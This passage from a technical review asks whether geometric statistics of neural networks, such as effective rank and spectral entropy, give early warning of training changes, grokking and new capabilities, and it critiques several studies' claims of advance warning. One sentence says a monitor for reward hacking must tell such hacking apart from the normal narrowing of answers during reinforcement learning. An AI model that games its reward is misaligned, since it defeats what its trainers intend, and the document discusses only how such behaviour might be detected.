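Full neural collapse requires balanced classes and more coordinates than classes. Language models meet neither condition, but they still move towards collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured neural collapse in hundreds of language models and found more of it in larger models and in those with more training. It also correlated with better generalisation, even among models of the same size.

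### What happens after pretraining

Li and colleagues followed the later training stages of Tülu 3.1, an instruction-following model with 8 billion weights, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right.

They attribute the rise in effective rank during preference tuning to the form of the loss. The method used here, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a loss equivalent to a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Earlier work found that contrastive losses raise effective rank in image networks.

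The fall during reinforcement learning came with a narrower range of answers. Li and colleagues gave the model competition mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of its attempts was right. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than before when allowed 16 attempts, but fewer when allowed 256. It had become more reliable on problems it could often solve, but had lost some of the variety that occasionally solved the others. A monitor for reward hacking has to distinguish hacking from this ordinary narrowing.

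All of this evidence comes from one pipeline, but results from a different kind of model give some support for the contraction. *SLPO* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written text. The effective rank of that series fell for every combination of model, dataset and training method. Consecutive vectors also became less similar, so the lower effective rank did not mean that the reasoning steps had merged.

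Supervised fine-tuning seems to rearrange a model's internals more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning created many new internal features and discarded many old ones, while reinforcement learning left most of them in place. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) measured how much of the local arrangement of representations survived each kind of training. The overlap scores were 0.05 to 0.13 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.46 to 0.58 for reinforcement learning.

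### How much two identical recipes differ

A single run can't show how much of a change is due to the recipe and how much to chance. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this by repeating the later stages of training with different random seeds. Using the open model Qwen3-1.7B, they measured which internal features are active together, rather than summarizing the cloud's shape. They listed each model's 10,000 strongest pairings between features at two layers, and defined the distance between two models as the share of distinct pairings across both lists that appeared on only one.

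Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 0.057 to 0.062 from its starting point. Two runs of the same fine-tuning ended 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half that distance. The effect of fine-tuning was still clearly larger than chance, as it was in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Preference tuning moved the model only slightly farther than the distance between reruns. The effect of light reinforcement learning was indistinguishable from that of a rerun, even though the model had learned its task.

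Chen and colleagues also found that recomputing the list of pairings on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as changing the random seed did. They had originally concluded that the effect of preference tuning grew with the number of steps, but they withdrew this conclusion because the apparent trend was no larger than the difference between processors.

They also checked the starting model and found that its connections were already as concentrated on a small share of features as they were after reinforcement learning, so the training had not caused the concentration. In the starting model, 1% of the active features received 42.7% of the total weight. Someone whose monitor takes its first reading after a training stage has begun could wrongly attribute an existing pattern to that stage.

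### Why the weights can look unchanged

In contrast, the spectra of the weights appear to change very little in the later stages. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared the weight matrices of 12 series of models before and after each stage, at sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. It treated each matrix's singular values as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after, which was at least 0.9999 for every stage. Stable rank changed by between −2.4% and +3.2%. Both measures depend mainly on the largest singular values, so they could miss changes among the small ones.

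He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, likewise found that the later stages multiply a model's main singular values by nearly the same factor. Multiplying all the singular values by the same factor doesn't change each direction's share of the total, so it doesn't change the effective rank either.

This is compatible with the large changes in activations, because the spectrum of a layer's output depends on the input as well as the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its first coordinate by 3 and its second by 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If the inputs have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, the outputs have a variance of 9 along each, and their effective rank is 2. If training then swaps the two multipliers, the singular values are still 3 and 1, but the output variances become 1 and 81, and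 the effective rank drops to 1.07.

Qi and colleagues found that changes of this general kind account for most of the benefit of the later stages. They split each change in the weights into a part that rescales the existing singular values and a part that alters a layer's input and output directions. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved mathematics scores, discarding the rescaling lowered the score by at most 4.3 points. The exception, a small model trained to imitate the far larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often got stuck reconsidering its answers, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

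Qi and colleagues did not measure activations, and Li and colleagues did not measure Tülu's weight spectra, so this explanation has not been tested directly on a single run.

### Low-rank updates in reinforcement learning

One can also subtract the old weight matrix from the new one and compute the spectrum of the difference. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the strongest direction of this difference, scaled up to the size of the whole difference. According to *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), that direction accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that a straight line fitted the direction's growth with an R² above 0.98 in most weight matrices, and used the first 125 steps to extrapolate to steps 500 and 1,000.

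The update still spans many directions. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found one large singular value and a long tail of small ones. The small ones together held nearly all of the update's energy (the sum of the squared singular values). For example, if one singular value is 10 and a thousand others are 1, the largest holds only 9% of the energy. The tail also mattered for other abilities. When Ye and colleagues removed it from a model with 32 billion weights, the model's instruction-following score fell from 53 to 47 and its score on a safety test fell from 87 to 82.

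A low-rank update is therefore normal in reinforcement learning and differs from rank collapse in the representations. The near-straight growth suggests that the weights drift steadily in a healthy run, although effective rank need not change steadily as a result.

### How much depends on the recipe

Most of the evidence so far concerns a few model families, each with its own training settings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such settings by training 108 small OLMo-style models. The models had 4 to 75 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. The researchers varied the batch size (the number of passages per training step) from 32 to 512. They also varied the learning rate, how far it falls by the end of training, and weight decay,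 which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weight matrix that turns the last representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They computed it from the matrix's singular values and expressed it as a share of its maximum. They also measured the effective rank of the hidden states (the final token's representations at the last layer), which is closer to what Li and colleagues tracked.

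| Change of recipe | Rank of the unembedding matrix | Rank of the hidden states | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Hardly changes | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises at high settings | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate | Hardly changes | No consistent trend | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate at the end | Rises | Falls | Rises |
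| More training tokens | Rises | No consistent trend | Falls |

The last row needs some caution because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed when they increased the number of tokens. The models trained on more tokens therefore also had larger batches, which raise the rank of the unembedding matrix on their own.

The best models often had a high-rank unembedding matrix, but rank was a poor guide to quality. Among the models with 28 million weights, those with a loss near 5 had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Among the smallest models, those with a loss of about 6.5 had ranks from 10% to 80%. Some of the smallest models performed well with an extremely low rank after training with weak weight decay, but their performance dropped sharply when Kulkarni and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision.

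The hidden states had a higher rank than the unembedding matrix, and their rank varied much less between recipes. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the loss, so models with higher-rank hidden states tended to be worse. For the unembedding matrix the correlation was −0.70, which means higher rank went with better models. Much of both correlations came from differences in model size and amount of training data. After Kulkarni and colleagues accounted for all the training settings, the correlations shrank to −0.05 for hidden states and −0.26 for the unembedding matrix. Adding either rank to a prediction based on model size, computation and data explained at most 0.3% more of the variation in loss.

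The rank of the original model's hidden states was the one partial exception. With the settings accounted for, its correlation with the loss was −0.68 after fine-tuning on Python code but only −0.31 after fine-tuning on mathematical web pages, so Kulkarni and colleagues do not treat the rank as a reliable predictor.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined a case in which falling rank accompanied a real problem. The smaller Pythia models get worse towards the end of pretraining, which earlier researchers attributed to a low-rank unembedding matrix. In Pythia-14M, the loss began to rise just as the rank fell abruptly. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model of the same size under the same conditions, except for one difference in how its layers compute attention (the operation that combines information from different tokens). Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. They then trained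 it on fewer tokens with a batch size of 32. The rank fell gradually to a much lower level, but the loss still did not rise.

Low rank alone therefore can't explain the deterioration. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the abruptness of the fall may matter, and that Pythia's attention design may have contributed. The comparison has too few runs to establish either.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared 108 finished models, whereas an alarm compares a run with its own past, so a sudden change within one run may still be informative. But their comparison does rule out using a healthy value from one training recipe as the threshold for another, and they advise against stopping a run just because its effective rank is falling.

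### What a monitor should expect

An alarm for falling effective rank would be prone to go off during warmup in every pretraining run. Switching it on after warmup would not be enough, since the rank normally falls again in the compression phase and in reinforcement learning. An alarm for rising rank would be prone to false alarms in the expansion phase and supervised fine-tuning. A monitor needs a separate reference for each stage, ideally built from several earlier runs of the same recipe so that it includes the variation between seeds.

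The hidden-state rank should leave its usual range when an engineer strengthens weight decay or ends training at a higher learning rate, even if nothing is wrong. Larger batches should mainly affect an alarm on the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues varied these settings between runs, so their results don't show how quickly the rank responds when a setting changes partway through a run. Moving the monitor to a different type of processor may also shift a sensitive measure, so it is worth recomputing the reference on the new hardware.

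The comparison with Pythia-14M suggests that the speed of a fall may be more informative than the level it reaches. But the harmless collapse during warmup is also fast, and the fall in Pythia-14M happened at the same time as the deterioration, so it would have given no warning.

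## Do they give warning of delayed generalisation in small models?

Researchers usually test warnings based on representation geometry on grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network soon gets every training problem right, but its accuracy on unseen problems stays near chance for thousands of steps before climbing to nearly 100%.

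Grokking is convenient to study because it is sudden and the training loss gives no sign of it. The experiments are also quick to repeat. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, trained each of their networks in 8 to 10 minutes on a laptop. Researchers can also produce runs without grokking by giving the network too few examples or scrambling the answers. In practice, nobody needs geometry to warn of grokking, since anyone with held-out problems can measure accuracy on them directly. The experiments test whether geometry changes before held-out accuracy does, under conditions about as favourable as they get.

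### Arithmetic on a clock

Most of these experiments use modular addition. With modulus 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 gives 2 because the count starts again at 0 after 4. There are 25 possible sums. Suppose a network trains on ten of them and then has to answer the other 15. It can memorise the ten, but that doesn't help with the rest. With modulus 197, there are 38,809 sums.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer (the attention-based design behind language models) solves this task once it has generalised. It places the numbers around circles and adds them by combining angles. Each circle takes up only two dimensions, so a network that relies on a few circles needs few dimensions overall. There is no reason to expect a network that has memorised thousands of unrelated answers to use so few. Grokking should therefore come with a fall in dimension,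 though the fall can serve as a warning only if it comes early.

### Local dimension falls as accuracy rises

*Less is More* tested this with a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 197. The researchers trained it on seven fractions of all the sums, from 10% to 50%, with five seeds each. They frequently computed the mean local dimension of up to 3,000 token vectors from the last layer. They used only the training sums, so this needed no held-out data.

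In every setting, the mean local dimension rose over the first few thousand steps. It then dropped markedly in the networks that generalised. The networks trained on 10% and 15% of the sums did not generalise within the 60,000 steps shown, and their local dimension stayed mostly flat after the initial rise. Local dimension therefore distinguished the two groups even though training accuracy was almost perfect in both.

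The drop coincided with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, both in individual seeds and in the averages. The results therefore do not show that it came first, although the paper's introduction describes it as anticipating grokking. Tang and colleagues found the same timing in their transformers, where local dimension rose to between 20 and 25 while the network was memorising, then fell to about 5 at the step where it generalised.

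Local dimension can therefore detect generalisation without held-out answers, which could be valuable where such answers are scarce. The evidence for its specificity is decent but limited, because the ten runs that did not generalise all had smaller training sets than the others, and some might have generalised with more training. Frequent measurement is also computationally demanding. It took 48 processor-core hours per run in *Less is More*, many times longer than training a network of this size.

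### Spectral entropy and a thousand steps of warning

Truong and colleagues make a more specific claim of advance warning. They trained a one-layer transformer on a fifth of the sums modulo 97, using ten seeds. Every 200 steps they computed the spectral entropy of the representations just before the output, on a probe set of 512 training sums. The networks memorised their training sums within about 500 steps and reached 99% accuracy on the remaining sums at step 14,360 on average. Over that time, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, which in a layer with 128 coordinates corresponds to going from 44 effective directions to 19.

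They report that entropy dropped below a threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in all ten runs, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps. But the threshold and the lead come from different calculations. The threshold is the average entropy at the step where the networks generalised, so some networks should still be above it when they generalise. In a repeat of the experiment with five seeds, entropy at generalisation was 0.555, 0.607, 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. Entropy falls steadily in these runs, so an alarm set at 0.609 would have gone off after generalisation in three of the five.

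The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a rule that raises an alarm when entropy falls by more than 0.05 within five readings (1,000 steps), about four times the average rate of decline. The alarm came before generalisation in all ten runs, but Truong and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

The size of the lead also depends on how generalisation is dated. Truong and colleagues date it to the first reading with 99% accuracy on unseen sums. Accuracy takes some time to climb that far from near zero, so part of the 1,020-step lead may fall within the climb. If so, their result is closer than it first appears to the one in *Less is More*, which compared the drop in dimension with the start of the climb. Comparing entropy with a simple alarm on test accuracy, set to go off at 10% for instance, would show how much warning entropy adds.

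The rule did less well on a second task, in which the network is given two ways of reordering five objects and has to work out the result of applying both. There are 120 possible answers. All ten networks generalised, after 4,380 steps on average, but the alarm went off beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the 1,000-step window, which is too slow for such short runs. Entropy at generalisation averaged 0.655 on this task, so the threshold from modular addition would not have worked either. Recalibrating the method for a new task would require training several networks to completion first.

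**Forecasting the date.** Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of steps left:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts generalisation in about 4,700 steps. The 95% margin for a single run is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so generalisation could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. The formula explains 54% of the variation in the time remaining.

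Two other figures look much better. The forecasts had an average error of 4.1% one step before generalisation, when predicting immediate generalisation would have been even more accurate. The mean advance notice was 12,370 steps, counted from the first step at which the forecast came within 20% of the true date. Nobody watching a run could identify that step, because computing the error requires knowing when generalisation will happen.

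The entropy gap predicted the time remaining much better than the size of the weights did (an R² of 0.51 against 0.07). However, the seven predictors compared did not include the number of steps already taken. Entropy falls steadily during training, so it would have some predictive power even if it only reflected how many steps had passed.

Truong and colleagues also slowed the fall in entropy by blending each representation with 10% of another example's at every training step. They trained on both the original and blended versions. Generalisation came about 5,000 steps later on average (p = 0.044). When they also forced the overall size of the weights to follow its normal course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks generalised within the 50,000-step limit. The size of the weights therefore can't explain the delay.

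This supports the idea that the collapse helps cause generalisation, although blending also alters the gradients and might slow learning in other ways. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They called the evidence causal in earlier versions of their paper, but "interventional" in the May 2026 version, including its title. The result has little bearing on false alarms, because the collapse could be necessary for generalisation and still occur in runs that never generalise.

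**Spectral entropy can collapse without generalisation.** This happened in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41. The MLP memorised its training sums, and its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold. Its accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. An entropy alarm would have given a false warning, much as the related statistic did in Howe's scored tests on new runs.

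Truong and colleagues conclude that a collapse in entropy is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation. The MLP's main directions never lined up with the circular patterns the task requires, whereas in the transformers that alignment grew as entropy fell. But checking for those patterns requires knowing the solution. Truong and colleagues also suggest abandoning a run if its entropy stays more than 0.05 above the threshold for 30,000 steps, and report that this rule identified every MLP that failed. However, it would have missed the MLP described above, whose entropy was far too low to trigger it.

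The failure doesn't seem to be a general property of MLPs, since Tang and colleagues used a different recipe to train MLPs that did generalise on modular addition. A collapse in an MLP may therefore be followed by generalisation in some settings but not in others.

### The embedding keeps compressing afterwards

Truong, who also led the entropy study, later found the opposite order for a related quantity, the effective rank of the embedding matrix (*At-Grok Is Not Converged*, 2026). This matrix stores one learned vector for each number before any layer has processed it. The networks were mainly MLPs learning addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong fixed the overall size of their weights at various levels, which changes how quickly they generalise, and trained six seeds at each level for 200,000 steps.

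The fastest networks on addition had an embedding rank of about 50 when they reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums, and about 7 at the end of training. After generalisation, the rank took a median of 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication to complete 90% of its remaining fall. This was about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. The figure stays above 10,000 steps under stricter or looser definitions of completion.

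A reading at the moment of generalisation therefore overstates the final rank, by a factor of three to five in most of these MLPs. It can also hide differences between networks. At two neighbouring weight levels, the ranks at generalisation were 46 and 48. The first network, which never quite reached perfect accuracy, ended training at 42, while the second fell to 12. The pattern was milder in transformers, with readings 1.3 to 1.5 times too high and a median lag of about 27,000 steps.

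The two studies are compatible because they measure different objects and time different parts of the curve. Spectral entropy describes the vectors that reach the output, which depend on every layer, while embedding rank describes a table of weights at the input. Later layers can leave a direction in that table unused, so the output representations could shrink to 19 effective directions while the embedding still spans 50. Weight decay might then slowly remove the unused directions, although Truong does not test this.

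The two studies also time the fall differently. The entropy study records when a rapid fall starts, and the audit records when a long one ends. All ten networks in the entropy study kept losing entropy after generalising, by another 0.039 on average. A statistic can therefore start to fall before generalisation and finish well after it, so whether it "leads" depends on which part of the fall triggers the warning.

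Truong also found that the timing depends on whether the network uses LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network to a common range. In a transformer without it, 87% of the total fall in embedding rank had happened by the time the network generalised. Adding LayerNorm and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%. If the rank fell from 50 to 10 in both cases, it would be about 15 at generalisation without LayerNorm and 40 with it. An alarm set at 20 would therefore go off before generalisation in the first network and after it in the second. The comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

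The cause remains unclear. Truong suspected that LayerNorm delays the fall by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and specified a test of this idea in advance. The idea failed the test, because a simpler rescaling of the embedding's output did not delay the fall, 90% of which came before generalisation.

In some MLPs with weak weight decay, the embedding rank settled at about 22 after the models generalised, then collapsed to about 4 much later, as the overall size of the weights roughly doubled. An alarm still set to trigger on a fall in rank would have gone off long after the generalisation it was meant to predict.

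### Loops in the embedding

Tang and colleagues looked for the circles directly, using persistent homology, a method for finding loops in a cloud of points. The method links every pair of points closer together than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Loops form as more points are linked, and disappear when the gaps inside them close. The longer a loop lasts, the more likely it is to reflect real structure. With four points at the corners of a square of side 1, a loop forms at distance 1, when the sides link up, and closes at 1.41, when the diagonals do. The difference, 0.41, is the loop's persistence.

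They applied this to the embedding vectors of transformers trained with three different moduli, after centring and rescaling them. With modulus 197, the persistence of the strongest loop stayed near 0.08 during memorisation, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalised. But in the transformers the loops changed about 1,000 steps after accuracy did, and in the MLPs the two changed at about the same time. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the lag in the transformers is only two checkpoints, but to give warning the loops would have to change before accuracy.

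This study has some of the best negative runs in the grokking literature, meaning runs in which the network doesn't generalise. Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned a share of the training answers. The transformers still generalised with up to 10% of the answers scrambled, but not with 20% or more. As the scrambling increased, the change in the loops and the generalisation faded together. The loops therefore seem specific to networks that learn the rule, but they appear too late to give warning.

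The signal may also be specific to tasks with a circular solution. On images of handwritten digits, the strongest loop grew slowly, with no sharp transition. However, Tang and colleagues followed the set-up of an earlier digit experiment whose delayed generalisation Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) judged spurious in *Two Speeds of Learning*. The unusual training recipe first damages the representations, so the later improvement is partly a recovery.

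### Measures that use the answers

Other researchers group representations by their correct answers. In modular addition, for example, all the sums that give 46 form one class. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) proposes dividing the distance between the centres of different classes by the spread within each class, measured in the second-to-last layer. If class centres are 10 units apart and the spread within a class is 2, the ratio is 5. Golwala presents this ratio as an early-detection signal, and reports that a common alternative, the overall size of the weights, consistently changes after the transition.

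Chou and colleagues explain why such a measure might rise early. They separate a network into the part that produces the representations and the final layer that computes answers from them. In grokking, the final layer fits the training examples before the representations can support a general rule. The representations meanwhile improve slowly and continuously. One measure behind this finding is the smallest number of random directions onto which the classes can be projected and still be separable at least half the time, so a smaller number means the classes are easier to tell apart.

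A gradual improvement leaves time for a warning but no obvious point at which to give it. These measures also need labels. If the labels are for held-out examples, the same data would give test accuracy directly, so the measures would have to give warning earlier than test accuracy, which is much simpler to compute.

Generalisation does not require well-separated classes either. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) tested this with neural collapse, an extreme form of class separation. The collapse appeared near the onset of generalisation, but networks generalised equally well when training prevented it. Only the flatness of the loss surface, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, consistently predicted generalisation. A monitor based on tight classes could therefore fail to detect generalisation.

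### Choosing a window can turn a lag into a lead

Another approach tracks how the weights move instead of examining representations. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) stacks a window of weight changes between successive checkpoints into a matrix and computes its singular values. Large values correspond to directions in which training moves consistently, and small ones mostly to noise. Xu calls the point of largest relative drop between consecutive values the spectral edge. If the values were 9, 7, 4, 3.6 and 3.3, the edge would fall between 7 and 4, where the ratio is 1.75.

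Xu reports that in related work this kind of statistic gave 600 to 1,700 steps of warning before grokking on modular arithmetic, bracket matching and a test of following simple commands. The 2026 paper applies the method to two small language models. In GPT-2, with 124 million weights and checkpoints every 200 steps, whether the spectral edge gave advance warning depended on the window size. The validation loss moved one reading before the edge when the window held 10 weight changes. With 20 they moved together, and with 30 the edge moved two readings before the loss.

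Xu interprets this as a real dependence on timescale, since a longer window averages over more of the run. But it also means that someone who picks the window after training can make the alarm lead or lag in the same run. The ratio is a second free choice, because Xu selected the one most strongly correlated with the loss, and that ratio changed with the window. Both choices would need to be fixed before the alarm is used on a new run.

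### When generalisation is lost again

A network that has learned to generalise can later lose that ability. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training far beyond the usual point and found a phase they call anti-grokking, in which training accuracy stays perfect while test accuracy falls, sometimes to chance. In one of their experiments, on handwritten digits, this took about 10 million steps, whereas a typical grokking study runs for about 50,000.

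The accuracy pattern is the same as before grokking, but the weights are different. Prakash and Martin examined them with WeightWatcher, and its alpha distinguished early from late memorisation. Anti-grokking was also strongly associated with "correlation traps", which are unusually large eigenvalues that remain after the matrix's entries are shuffled. Simpler measures, such as overall weight size and activation sparsity, did not distinguish the late phase from successful generalisation.

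The method needs no test data, which makes it attractive for very long runs. But its association with the late phase does not show that it can warn of that phase in advance. Truong and colleagues suggest that spectral entropy might rebound as generalisation fails, but their runs were much too short to test this.

A milder loss of generalisation occurs in ordinary fine-tuning. *Less is More* trains BERT, an older language model, to recognise emotions in dialogue. After one pass through the data, the mean local dimension had dropped from 9.94 to about 7.25. It then rose to about 8 over the remaining passes while the loss on held-out dialogues climbed, so the rise did not precede the overfitting. Some of what the model was learning was still useful, since its average score across the emotion classes kept improving for about three passes.

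### Timing compared

The table covers the statistics that need no labels. A lead means that the statistic changed before performance on unseen data did.

| Statistic | Object measured | Study | Lead or lag | Seeds | Negative runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | Last-layer token vectors | *Less is More* | Neither: falls as accuracy rises | 5 per training fraction | Yes, with too few training sums; mostly flat |
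| Local dimension | Second-layer token vectors | Tang and colleagues | Neither: falls as accuracy rises | 5 | None for this statistic |
| Spectral entropy | Representations before the output | Truong and colleagues | Leads by 1,020 steps on addition; early in 5 of 10 runs on reordering | 10 per task | An MLP, in which entropy also collapsed |
| Effective rank | Embedding weights | Truong | Finishes falling at least 10,000 steps late in MLPs | 6 per setting for MLPs, 3 for transformers | None |
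| Persistence of loops | Embedding weights | Tang and colleagues | Lags by about 1,000 steps in transformers; no lag in MLPs | 5 | Yes, with scrambled answers; the signal faded |
| Spectral edge | Changes in the weights | Xu | Either, depending on the window | 4 for the smaller language model | None |

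## Do they give warning of new capabilities in language models?

In a network that learns only modular addition, there is one event to predict, but a language model learns many abilities from the same text, some within a few hundred training steps of each other. A statistic is useful for warning only if its signals relate to a particular ability, or at least don't appear when no new ability is coming.

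The most direct evidence comes from two researchers, each working alone. Billa compared the collapse of effective rank with the learning of many tasks. Howe studied only one ability but scored every warning as a forecast, and included negative runs and new test runs.

### Eight tasks in one network

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on an even mixture of eight tasks. The easier tasks are copying digits, reversing them, comparing two numbers, and telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The harder ones are addition, remainders after division, sorting and multiplication. Each task has three levels, which for multiplication range from one digit by one digit to two digits by two digits.

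That makes 144 combinations of task, level and network, and the network learned the task in 142 of them. The smallest network did not learn two-digit multiplication in 100,000 steps, and the largest had not learned it when Billa stopped training it after 18,000.

The early collapse in RankMe was deeper for some tasks than for others. For remainders, its lowest value was close to 2 at every network size, which Billa attributes to a solution that fits on a circle. For multiplication, the lowest value was higher in larger networks.

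The collapse counted as a precursor if RankMe reached its lowest point before the network learned the task. For addition, remainders and multiplication at the intermediate level, this happened in all 54 cases, which covered six network sizes with three random seeds each. The collapse did not precede learning on the easy tasks, because the larger networks learned them during the collapse. For example, the largest network could compare two-digit numbers with over 50% accuracy by step 100.

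The depth of the collapse also poorly predicted which task the network would learn next. In an earlier version of the study, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (2026), Billa checked whether RankMe at its low point put pairs of tasks in the order in which the network learned them. RankMe ordered 88% of pairs with one easy and one hard task correctly, compared with 50% by guessing, but a reader could order those pairs from the task descriptions alone.

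RankMe was right 78% of the time for pairs of hard tasks, mostly because sorting was clearly the easiest of them and multiplication the hardest. For pairs of easy tasks, it was right 27% of the time. Some pairs changed order between network sizes, and RankMe predicted the direction of the change only 26% of the time.

### What a perfect record is worth

No network learned the intermediate level of the three hard tasks before step 2,600, so an alarm set for step 1,000 in every run would have had the same 54 successes.

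Billa searched for the low point only within the first 10,000 steps, so any task learned later than that was guaranteed to count as a success, because the collapse had to come first. Eight of the 142 successes are of this kind, all at the hardest level.

How often the collapse came first also depends on what counts as learning a task. The table shows the results for the hard tasks under different definitions. In the middle columns, a task counts as learned once the log-probability of the right answer has moved a certain fraction of the way from its initial to its final value, and the fraction varies across columns.

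| Network | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | 90% | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 weights | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |

(The last column falls to 89% apparently because it includes the easiest level of each task, which the larger networks sometimes learned within 1,000 steps.)

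Billa reasonably prefers the accuracy definition, because a network that has come halfway in log-probability can't yet do the task. The collapse does come before usable performance, but the zeros in the first column mean that the network was already making progress on every hard task before RankMe reached its low point.

The only possible test for false alarms is two-digit multiplication in the smallest network. After the same collapse, the network learned one level of multiplication at step 1,600 and another at step 6,900, but never learned a third, so an alarm based on the collapse could not have distinguished the three cases.

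Even this run is a doubtful negative example, because the network may just have been slow to learn two-digit multiplication. In a side experiment, Billa froze the output layer of a network of the same size for the first 1,000 steps, and that network learned the task at step 84,000.

The freezing experiment tested whether the early collapse affects later learning. In one run, freezing the output layer delayed the hardest addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed addition. Billa concludes that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence.

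### Why everything collapses at once

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, suggest a reason for such a general collapse. They trained a one-layer transformer to read a list of numbers and output the sum of each number and the one before it, modulo 17. Within about 50 steps, it was mostly repeating one token, and its representations at different output positions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

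The network had not yet learned which inputs to attend to. Over the next 100 steps its attention gradually shifted to the right ones and the representations separated again, while the loss hardly moved. Then the loss dropped suddenly. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right inputs by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at only 0.6 and the network learned sooner. Reducing that attention kept the network collapsed for longer and delayed learning.

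Researchers found the same kind of collapse early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, so it seems to be normal in transformers that have not yet learned where to attend. The recovery may therefore be more informative than the collapse. But their similarity measure compares positions within one output, while RankMe compares different examples.

Billa found that the size of RankMe's recovery correlated with the time a task took to learn (0.74), but a task that takes longer also gives RankMe more time to recover. The speed of the recovery did not predict the order in which a network learned its tasks.

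### The gap of 49,000 steps

Billa then measured RankMe in three Pythia models with prompts for skills such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. The early collapse appeared with all the prompt sets, but RankMe did not consistently change before a skill improved. In the 160-million-weight model it changed afterwards, and in the 410-million-weight model the results were mixed. Earlier work found that the 2.8-billion-weight model's arithmetic improved sharply at around step 65,000. At that point RankMe was falling steadily for all the prompt sets, with no distinctive change for arithmetic.

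One result looked much better. On a logical-deduction task, the change in the 2.8-billion-weight model's geometry preceded the ability by about 49,000 steps, counted from step 1,000 to step 50,000. RankMe for this task reached its lowest value at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training.

Neither end of that interval is convincing. It starts with the recovery from a collapse that every prompt set goes through in the first few hundred steps. It ends at an accuracy of 24%, although for the small networks Billa requires 50% at three checkpoints in a row. By that standard, the model had only just reached the threshold when training ended, and the gap would be about 142,000 steps or undefined.

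The 410-million-parameter model collapsed in the same way but never retained the ability to do the task. Treating the recovery at step 1,000 as a warning would have produced a false alarm for the smaller model and given no indication of when the larger one would gain the ability.

RankMe may mostly reflect the prompts. Billa ranked the prompt sets by RankMe in the 160-million-weight and 2.8-billion-weight models, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 shared checkpoints. If RankMe mainly tracked what each model could do, the rankings should not agree so closely between two models that differ so much in ability. Billa suggests that a precursor appears only when the training data is organised into distinct tasks, which ordinary text is not.

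### How an impressive lead disappeared

Howe set out to test warnings more strictly. A warning rule is allowed to trigger in at most 5% of negative runs. Howe chooses the rule's threshold on one set of runs and scores the rule on another, with at least five negative runs in each set.

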